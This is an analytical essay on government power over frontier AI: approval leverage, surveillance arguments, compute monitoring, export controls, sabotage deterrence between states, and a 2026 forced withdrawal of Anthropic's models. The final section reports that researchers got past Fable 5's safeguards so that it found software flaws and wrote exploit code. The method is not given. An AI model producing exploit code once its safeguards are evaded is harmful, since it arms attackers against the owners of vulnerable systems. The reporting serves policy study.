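An official who wants a model to give different answers can delay its approval without punishing anyone. If a developer expects its new model to earn $20 million a day and can't release it without approval, an extra month of review loses the developer $600 million. Having the model speak more kindly of the president would cost very little by comparison. The agency doesn't even have to ask, since the developer can guess what would speed things up. And because the agency never issues a refusal, the developer has nothing to appeal.

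Loesel (2026), an analyst at a free-market think tank, fears in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* that the United States could drift in this direction. He wrote in May, when the White House was reportedly considering a review of frontier models before release. An agency might begin by asking a developer to show that its model won't help to build a cyberweapon. Under a later administration, it might ask why the model's answers conflict with federal policy. Loesel's example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public chatbots and similar services in 2023. Over time, Loesel says, regulators turned the register into a licensing system by withholding approval until a model conformed to "core socialist values".

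The Chinese case shows how quickly a government can adapt a registration rule to political ends. But China was censoring the internet long before it registered any algorithms, so the register didn't create the wish to censor. Loesel concludes that any such checkpoint will inevitably become a political tool, but this one example isn't enough to support that. He proposes instead that developers voluntarily share their models with government testers before release. That removes the formal veto, though a company that depends on the government's goodwill may still find it hard to refuse.

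American officials have used other kinds of leverage over speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA, which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to go easy on insurers if they stopped doing business with it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this would violate the First Amendment if true. The regulator had real authority over insurers, and the alleged abuse was in what she wanted in return for leniency. In July 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". This is also a procurement rule, so developers can still sell a different version to everyone else. If an agency required models to meet the same standards before release, the public could not choose a different version.

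No rule can keep a safety agency away from speech entirely, because testing whether a model will explain how to make a virus means testing what the model says. But the agency can limit its tests to a published list of dangerous abilities. If it then tested a model's answers about vaccines or elections, the developer could point out that these are not on the list.

### The vulnerable world

Punishment and approval affect developers that the authority already knows about. A reckless developer might work in secret, and to find one the authority would have to monitor people who have done nothing wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most general argument for very broad surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

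Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn one yet more because of luck than care. He asks what would have happened if a nuclear explosion had needed only glass, metal and a battery instead of rare materials and a large industry.

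The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The condition has these features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns;
- the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems between states;
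- people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

If an easily made weapon appears, as in the earlier example of 10,000 groups with a model that can design a virus, one attempt may be enough. Bostrom considers ways of preventing it. Holding back all technological progress seems to him hardly realistic, though slowing particular dangerous technologies may help. Changing people's motives would have to work on nearly everyone, because the danger comes from the few who remain. That leaves policing good enough to stop almost every attempt before it succeeds, and the police can't know in advance whom to watch. He illustrates the extreme case with a "freedom tag", a device that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones whose recordings AI systems check for suspicious behaviour. (The name is ironic.)

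Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, though other reasons may outweigh it. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that anyone should build such a system. He accepts that both surveillance and global governance could help a despot crush a rebellion, and that even a system kept in reserve creates a danger of "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone else could activate it. As one safeguard, he suggests designing the system so that it can operate only if several independent parties consent.

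The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued much of the opposing case in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes have been vulnerable to changes of leader and to comparison with freer countries. Better surveillance would make changes of leader less dangerous to a regime, and a world government would leave no freer countries for comparison. He put the chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years, and then last at least another thousand, at 5%. He admits this is a guess, but it should be weighed alongside the chance of drawing a black ball.

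Another reply is Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience. Good defences might make an attack survivable and pervasive policing unnecessary. Bostrom would answer that there may be no defence against some "black balls", his term for technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them. His hypothesis is also hard to test, because a long run of harmless inventions is little evidence that the next one will be harmless.

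Even an accurate system would disturb many innocent people. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning an attack, and that monitors detect 99% of them but wrongly flag one innocent person in 10,000. They would flag 990 plotters and about 800,000 innocent people. Investigators would have to search roughly 800 innocent people for each plotter, and a government could easily hide a few hundred critics among the 800,000.

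The FBI tapped the telephone of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and in 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance. The charges included his past links with communists but also his opposition to a rapid programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The US Department of Energy annulled the decision in 2022, citing a flawed process. The surveillance had a legitimate purpose, because there were Soviet spies at Los Alamos, but officials still used it against a scientist whose advice they disliked.

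### Watching chips instead of people

Finding a hidden AI project may require much less than this. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and a building to house them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is easier to govern than data or ideas, because it can be detected and measured and only a few companies make the chips. They also warn that controls on computing power could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing.

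A modern AI chip such as the H100 might do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in Anthropic's proposal for legislators, would take 10,000 such chips about 29 days. A university laboratory with eight chips would need 99 years. An authority could therefore ignore the laboratory and watch only the sites with thousands of chips.

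This protection may not last. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for five years, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 180, and the eight chips could do the equivalent training in about 200 days. The authority would then have to either accept that small groups can train such a model or start watching them.

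Monitoring large sites also does little about open weights, because someone who has downloaded a dangerous model needs far fewer chips to run or adapt it than its developer needed to train it. A cloud company that reports who is renting 10,000 chips reveals little about ordinary people, but if it reports every program its customers run, the government learns what newspapers and opposition parties are doing with AI. The authority could limit this by collecting only the amount of computing used and enough technical detail to recognise a large training run. Watching large sites can thus avoid most monitoring of individuals for a few years, provided that the authority doesn't also try to control what people do with models that are already public.

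### A ban that could reach ordinary researchers

A law's wording can bring individuals under its restrictions before advances in the technology do. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill, which has not become law, would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects, as its title indicates, that the bill would cover AI that already exists.

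Sanders has called AI a "national emergency", according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Newsweek, 2026). If superintelligence could escape human control, a law that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late, so there is good reason to cover precursors too. A general ban also has an advantage over licensing, because it gives officials no permits to sell or reserve for their friends.

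But a broad ban gives officials another kind of discretion. In November Casar described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Even this needs a careful definition. If a doctoral student asked a coding model to rewrite the program that trains a much smaller model, and the small model improved, the student would have used AI to build better AI, on a single chip. If the law set no minimum size, thousands of students would be breaking it, and prosecutors could single out one who had criticised the new department. A threshold based on computing power would protect the student, but Congress would have to keep lowering it as training needed less computing power, until the law covered students again.

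### How governments have used emergency powers

If AI is an emergency, evidence from other emergencies is relevant. *Emergencies*, by Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2022), examines what happens after natural disasters in countries whose constitutions give the government different emergency powers. About nine in ten constitutions contain such provisions. The more advantages these provisions gave the executive, the more people died in disasters of similar severity, even though the powers are meant to save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found that basic rights suffered more where a government could declare an emergency more easily.

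Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and finds that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode during a state of emergency. Selection may explain part of this, because a leader who already wants to weaken democracy has a reason to declare an emergency. Evidence from natural disasters is better on this point because leaders can't cause them, though countries with strong emergency powers may also differ in other ways. Neither study covers technology regulation, and a licensing agency working under an ordinary statute has much less power than a government ruling by decree. The findings apply most directly to a containment authority that acts through emergency orders.

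Withholding containment powers in advance also carries a risk, because a government without them will still act after an AI catastrophe, and frightened legislators may then grant it more power than they would have accepted beforehand. In the US, the Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and only one senator voted against it. The act let investigators demand records "relevant" to a terrorism inquiry, and the government later secretly used this provision to collect records of nearly all Americans' telephone calls. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the act had never authorised this collection. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in 2014 that it knew of no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

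One civil-liberties argument, then, is to pass a containment law early, while critics can still get limits into it. Bjørnskov and Voigt's work suggests that the limits matter more than the timing, since many of the provisions they studied had been in the constitution long before the disaster. A law passed in calm conditions could do as much harm as one passed in a panic if it lets one official declare an emergency and decide how long it lasts.

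## Would the power be used against foreign rivals?

A constitution can protect a government's critics at home, but it does little for a developer in another country, and no international court can make a great power back down. Suppose American officials believe that a Chinese company is about to lose control of a model, and they sabotage its training run. If they are right, they may have prevented a catastrophe. Whether they are right or wrong, they have also kept American companies ahead. Officials in Beijing would see the leader wreck its closest competitor's work, just as they would if the Americans had acted only to stay ahead.

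A government's treatment of its own developers is a better clue to its motives for attacking. If it fears a type of AI, it should be willing to stop its own developers from building it too, or at least to accept a common limit. If it stops only foreign developers, its lead grows, as company A's did when the authority halted only company B. The clue can mislead, though, because a government may sincerely believe that its own developers are the careful ones.

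### Preventive war as a commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that agree on who would probably win could both do better by settling their dispute peacefully, on roughly the terms they would expect from a war. James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason they sometimes fight anyway is that states can't bind themselves to keep a promise. A rising state might promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that, and once it is stronger it will have reason to demand more. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

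In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, whether or not it expects to be attacked. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Fearon suggests that Russia might have liked to avoid a war by promising restraint in the Balkans, but that the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth making. Neither state in the model misjudges the other or is unusually greedy, so better intelligence and better intentions would not be enough to keep the peace.

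Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. Say that the rising state would win a war today with probability p, that its chance will soon grow by Δ, and that a war destroys a fraction d of the prize. If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) of the prize. If it waits, it will have to concede as much as the rising state could then win by fighting, which leaves it 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). When both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state does better by fighting now if

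Δ(1 − d) > d

Suppose the rising state's chance is 30% today and a war would destroy 20% of the prize. The declining state can expect 56% of the prize if it fights now. If the rival's chance is about to reach 50%, waiting leaves the declining state 60%, so it keeps the peace. If the rival's chance is about to reach 60%, waiting leaves it only 52%, so it attacks. The threshold depends heavily on how destructive the conflict would be:

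| Share of the prize that conflict destroys | Smallest shift in power that makes an attack worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2 percentage points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 40% | 67 points |
| 50% | 100 points |

A war that destroyed half of everything would almost never be worth starting, which is one reason nuclear powers have avoided fighting each other. AI is worrying because a sudden leap could cause a very large shift in power, while sabotage seems to offer a way to attack that destroys little. But the attacker also has to count the risk of a wider war. If sabotage destroyed 1% of the prize and carried a one-in-ten chance of a war that destroyed half of it, the expected loss would be about 6%, and so would the threshold for attacking. Sabotage also settles less than a war does in the model, because the victim can rebuild.

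Either country could be the declining one. American leaders might fear that China will catch up, and Chinese leaders might fear that their nuclear deterrent will stop working once the United States has superintelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to this situation and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence. The risk depends heavily on speed, because Powell's condition compares the benefit of avoiding war with the shift in power in a single period. States may therefore be able to bargain through a slow shift even if a sudden one of the same size would lead to war.

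Fearon also argues that a rising state may have good reason to give away part of its new strength, because that removes the motive for attacking it. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals take compensating gains. A country with a large lead in AI could likewise share its models or accept a limit on them, provided other countries could check that it had done so.

### Sabotaging whoever pulls ahead

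*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the temptation to attack as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, first by covertly interfering with training runs and, if nothing milder worked, by physically attacking data centres.

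The three authors think the threat of sabotage prevents a monopoly because no state will gamble on a project that its rivals can ruin. Hendrycks and Khoja add that such projects are easy targets at present. The data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. The clearest red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without people. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threats to keep the peace only for some years, and they hope that fear of sabotage will eventually push states into inspections and enforceable limits.

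They reply to the complaint that this is coercive by arguing that the bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage is self-defence. That is persuasive if the bid is real. But the balance also requires every major power to stay vulnerable. If one country learned to protect its own data centres and could still reach everyone else's, it would have the monopoly that the scheme is supposed to prevent. This is why the proposal discourages states from hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could take as an escalation. A smaller country that can't sabotage either superpower has no veto, so the scheme seems to protect a duopoly more than the independence of states in general.

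### Detection, escalation and blame

A missile launch is hard to miss, which helps nuclear deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that progress towards superintelligence is much harder to see. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and wrongly concluding that China is surging ahead. Each side might also attack early because it expects the other to do so.

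The threat may not be credible either. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that under the American nuclear policy of 2018, a damaging enough cyberattack might draw a nuclear response, so Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war. A successful attack might also achieve little, since the victim could rebuild or move the training elsewhere. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to resist hackers, missile strikes would be the only option left, and that would be dangerously unstable.

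Another difficulty is that a victim might not know who attacked it. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's code and methods. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, because a developer has reason to fear sabotage whoever carries it out. That is right about deterrence, but it leaves out how governments might react. A government may retaliate against the wrong country or, if it expects sabotage, mistake an ordinary hardware fault for an attack.

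Hendrycks and Khoja's stronger general reply is that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They would rather have states discuss red lines and show displeasure in small steps than attack in a panic. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice. These are good arguments for communication between the governments but weaker ones for announcing a policy of attacking first, because the announcement gives each side's generals a reason to prepare attacks and to suspect the other side's preparations.

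Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". His paper *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, stay roughly level, and protect their infrastructure so that a first strike would fail. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, with no moment at which one side could disarm the other. If he is right, Powell's condition may never hold. If AI research instead speeds up suddenly, the promise not to attack would be as hard to enforce as any other, and well-protected data centres would also help a country seeking dominance. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not overcome the distrust between the two countries.

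### American chip controls

States have so far relied on export controls, a gentler measure. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It cited China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. A few weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had also openly sought an advantage, saying that the country must keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. Unlike the containment of a reckless developer, the controls apply to Chinese companies as a group, so a Chinese laboratory can't escape them by being careful.

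The policy has changed direction several times. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the proceeds. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences for the most advanced chips. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month enforcement gap, though some officials disputed that it ever existed. In June the department used export controls against Anthropic's models, and in October the government told civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI.

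On 16 November the US Commerce Department extended its controls to rented computing power. According to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing from advanced chips. Exports of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, because the department thinks buyers there might pass them on. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has wide discretion over which buyers face extra safeguards. He can use that discretion to reward friendly countries and companies as well as to stop smugglers.

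The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Treasury Secretary said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict it. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports Trump's suggestion that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, officials were weighing the control against trade and good relations with China, which would be odd if they thought a catastrophe was close. But Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motive, and governments do sometimes give up real safety for such benefits.

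China treats the controls as an attempt to hold it back. Its commerce ministry accused the United States of having "generalized the concept of national security" and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China could also withhold rare earths, which manufacturers of electronics and weapons need, because it refines about 90% of the world's supply. A deadline in the two countries' minerals deal was approaching when the US rule came out, according to Stan's *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (2026).

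### Three months behind

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that US export controls have failed. China's developers came closer to the frontier during three years of tightening, and the restrictions may have helped by forcing them to work cheaply. Chinese open-weight models' share of use on OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. After the United States allowed some sales of H200 chips, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying them so that the laboratories would use Chinese chips.

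The narrowing gap doesn't prove that the controls had no effect, because nobody knows how fast China would have advanced with all the chips it wanted. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Chinese companies would have little reason to rent restricted chips in Malaysia if equally good ones were plentiful at home. The OpenRouter figures measure popularity, and a cheap model can be popular without being the most capable.

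Raschka estimates that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best public closed models in December 2026, which gives a rough test of whether denial can hold. Epoch AI, a research group, finds a similar average gap of four months for open-weight models since January. These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on tests whose questions are public but 8–10 months on private ones, which developers can't train for. If the same ratio applied to Kimi, it would be five or six months behind.

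Even six months is too short if the aim is to permanently keep a dangerous ability from a careless developer. Kimi's weights are already public, though the delay gave defenders some time. The number of copies a country can run matters too. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies for research or hacking. Controls may therefore preserve a large advantage in the number of copies after they have lost most of their effect on model quality. That advantage is much more useful to a government that wants to win the competition than to one that wants to prevent a single disaster.

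A three-month lead would matter more if AI sped up AI research, as it did for company A. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei's argument that, through this speedup, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage."

### A lead for the democracies

Amodei wants democracies to have that advantage. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the chip supply, build powerful AI quickly, and delay their adversaries' access to it. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it, until even its adversaries preferred to accept the same terms. His June 2026 essay again calls for shared supply chains and tighter chip controls. It compares a nation with AI facing one without it to Marines fighting medieval swordsmen, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads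 like a Cold War playbook*.

If somebody is going to dominate, there are strong reasons to prefer a country whose voters can remove its leaders, because an autocracy with far better surveillance and weapons might never fall. Amodei has also argued that a comfortable lead lets democracies slow down and build AI more carefully.

A wider lead over China would give American companies room to slow down, but they may not do so, because the lead does nothing to slow their race with one another. A democracy might also use the advantage against its own citizens. Amodei recognizes this danger and calls for a ban on the domestic use of autonomous weapons and for tighter limits on mass surveillance. But these restrictions would have to hold during the years when the government had its greatest advantage over everyone else, including the courts.

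The strategy also has a commitment problem. The more likely the coalition is to gain a decisive lead, the stronger its rivals' reasons to attack first. The coalition can promise them a share of the benefits, but nobody could make it keep that promise once it is dominant. To be credible, the offer would have to give rivals something early that the coalition couldn't easily take back, such as working models or some control over the chips, and that would reduce its lead.

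Graylin and Rosenwasser dispute the premise that China is racing without restraint. They point out that over 700 models had completed China's mandatory security filing by the end of 2025, and argue that a country racing without restraint would have bought Nvidia's H200 chips. China's decision not to buy them is good evidence that Beijing values self-sufficiency over speed. The filings are weaker evidence of caution about catastrophe, because Chinese regulators also use them to control the content models produce.

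### The bargain over nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, is the best-known case of powerful states keeping a technology while persuading nearly everyone else to give it up. It recognises as nuclear powers the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

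In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit their spread, though American security guarantees and the cost of building a bomb also held countries back. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. None of the five nuclear states that the treaty recognizes has disarmed in more than half a century. In 1998, after India's nuclear tests, the Indian minister Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

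A similar bargain for AI would let the current leaders keep their frontier models while other countries accepted inspections in exchange for access to AI services. (An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority instead.) Judging by the nuclear treaty, an unequal bargain can last if most countries fear the spread of a weapon more than they resent the privilege, but the privileged countries will be slow to carry out their side. Countries might be less willing to accept such terms for AI, because they might lose much of their future economy by giving up frontier models, whereas the bomb is a weapon they would hope never to use. Enforcement would also be harder, because a model, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied onto a hard drive.

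### What happened after Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, because Israel believed Iraq would use it to make a bomb. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, and supporters of preventive strikes often count the attack as a success. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, says that this strike and the one on a Syrian reactor in 2007 delayed both programmes for longer than the technical damage alone would explain. It adds that Israel's enemies have since learned to make their facilities harder to attack.

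The evidence from Iraqi sources is less encouraging. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concludes that the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, though it also forced the country onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was badly run, but after a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and only the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War ended the work. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that the strike gained much time, because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

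Both sides can cite this case because, as Braut-Hegghammer found, the strike closed one route to the bomb and made Iraq more determined to find another. We can still only infer how long Iraq would have needed without the attack, and there are few other cases to compare because such attacks are relatively rare, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. This small record is directly relevant to Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal, which they liken to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

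An AI project might recover faster than Iraq did. Its researchers would still know how to build the model, and copies of the code and weights might survive in another building. After an attack, its government would have good reason to spread the work over smaller, secret sites. That would slow training, but it would also hide the project from foreign intelligence services and from outside safety experts who might have noticed a problem.

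## What did the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 show?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which the government had mostly aimed at Chinese AI, to force the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. No one had publicly shown by then that the models had done harm. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness". No other real episode comes as close to preventive containment of a frontier developer. The US government had applied such controls to AI hardware before, but never to withdraw an AI model from paying customers, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

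### Ten days in June

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, after weeks of infighting in his administration over how strict it should be. He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of frontier models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out the terms. A developer may ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this, using classified tests of how well models can hack. The developer may then give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence.

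Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past those safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House.

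Officials and Anthropic disagree about the calls that followed. David Sacks, who had left the White House by then, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. According to the think tank CEPA, Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details, and that nobody genuinely asked for its cooperation.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred "any foreign national" from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, while its older models stayed available.

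### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. Restoring Mythos first makes sense if officials cared most about who had access, since Anthropic had vetted the Mythos users and anyone could sign up for Fable. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

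By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government early access to models that are significantly more capable than existing ones in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It promised to report serious bypasses quickly, share its reports on malicious users with the government before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government tests and research. Anthropic describes these promises as a mixture of existing cooperation and its own new proposals, while the law firm Steptoe calls them conditions for the models' return. Both may be accurate, because a company whose best product is offline has a strong reason to propose whatever will bring it back.

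Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order disclaiming any approval requirement. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

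### A licence requirement for one company

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, can privately inform a single company in writing that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The requirement applies at once, whereas American agencies normally publish a draft of a new rule and invite comments first.

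The bureau had used such letters before, for example to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters usually concerned particular customers, and the bureau often followed them with a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* therefore says that the use of a letter was not new but that the breadth of this order was unprecedented.

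Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the department cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses and users connected with a limited set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the department applied the order to foreigners from every country, and it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This description fits a frontier model better, but the provision still covers only exports, and lawyers disagree about whether using a model is an export.

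When someone in Toronto uses Fable, a prompt goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, but the model's weights stay where they are. Export law also covers "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. The Harvard essay argues that a user receives no such release. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

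The department could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means collecting huge numbers of the model's answers and training another model on them. American companies, including Anthropic, complain about this. But the deemed-export rule exempts the version of an ordinary program that a computer runs, even though engineers can work backwards from it to the source code.

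The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government's position is at least plausible. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. But to ban all foreign use on this ground, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block such answers, which is the fact in dispute. A control on the weights alone would have a firmer legal basis, but it would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including people needed to repair the safeguards. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

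Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to stop everyone from using Fable, including Americans, and knew that banning foreigners from using it would have this effect. If so, they used their power over exports to control domestic sales.

No court has ruled on the forced withdrawal. Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, and they lost access to the models. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the department had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and that a model's answers are informational material of the kind that Congress has exempted from sanctions. It planned to ask for an injunction.

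After access returned, Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer complaining that an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Anthropic was not a party to the case, and it had a reason to negotiate instead of suing because it needed the department's approval to get its models back quickly. An agency can thus issue a doubtful order, lift it within three weeks, and still have the same power the next time.

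### How serious was the flaw?

Sacks said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company's recklessness in handling the flaw had damaged the government's trust. On this account, the export control was a last resort against a company that had refused a reasonable request.

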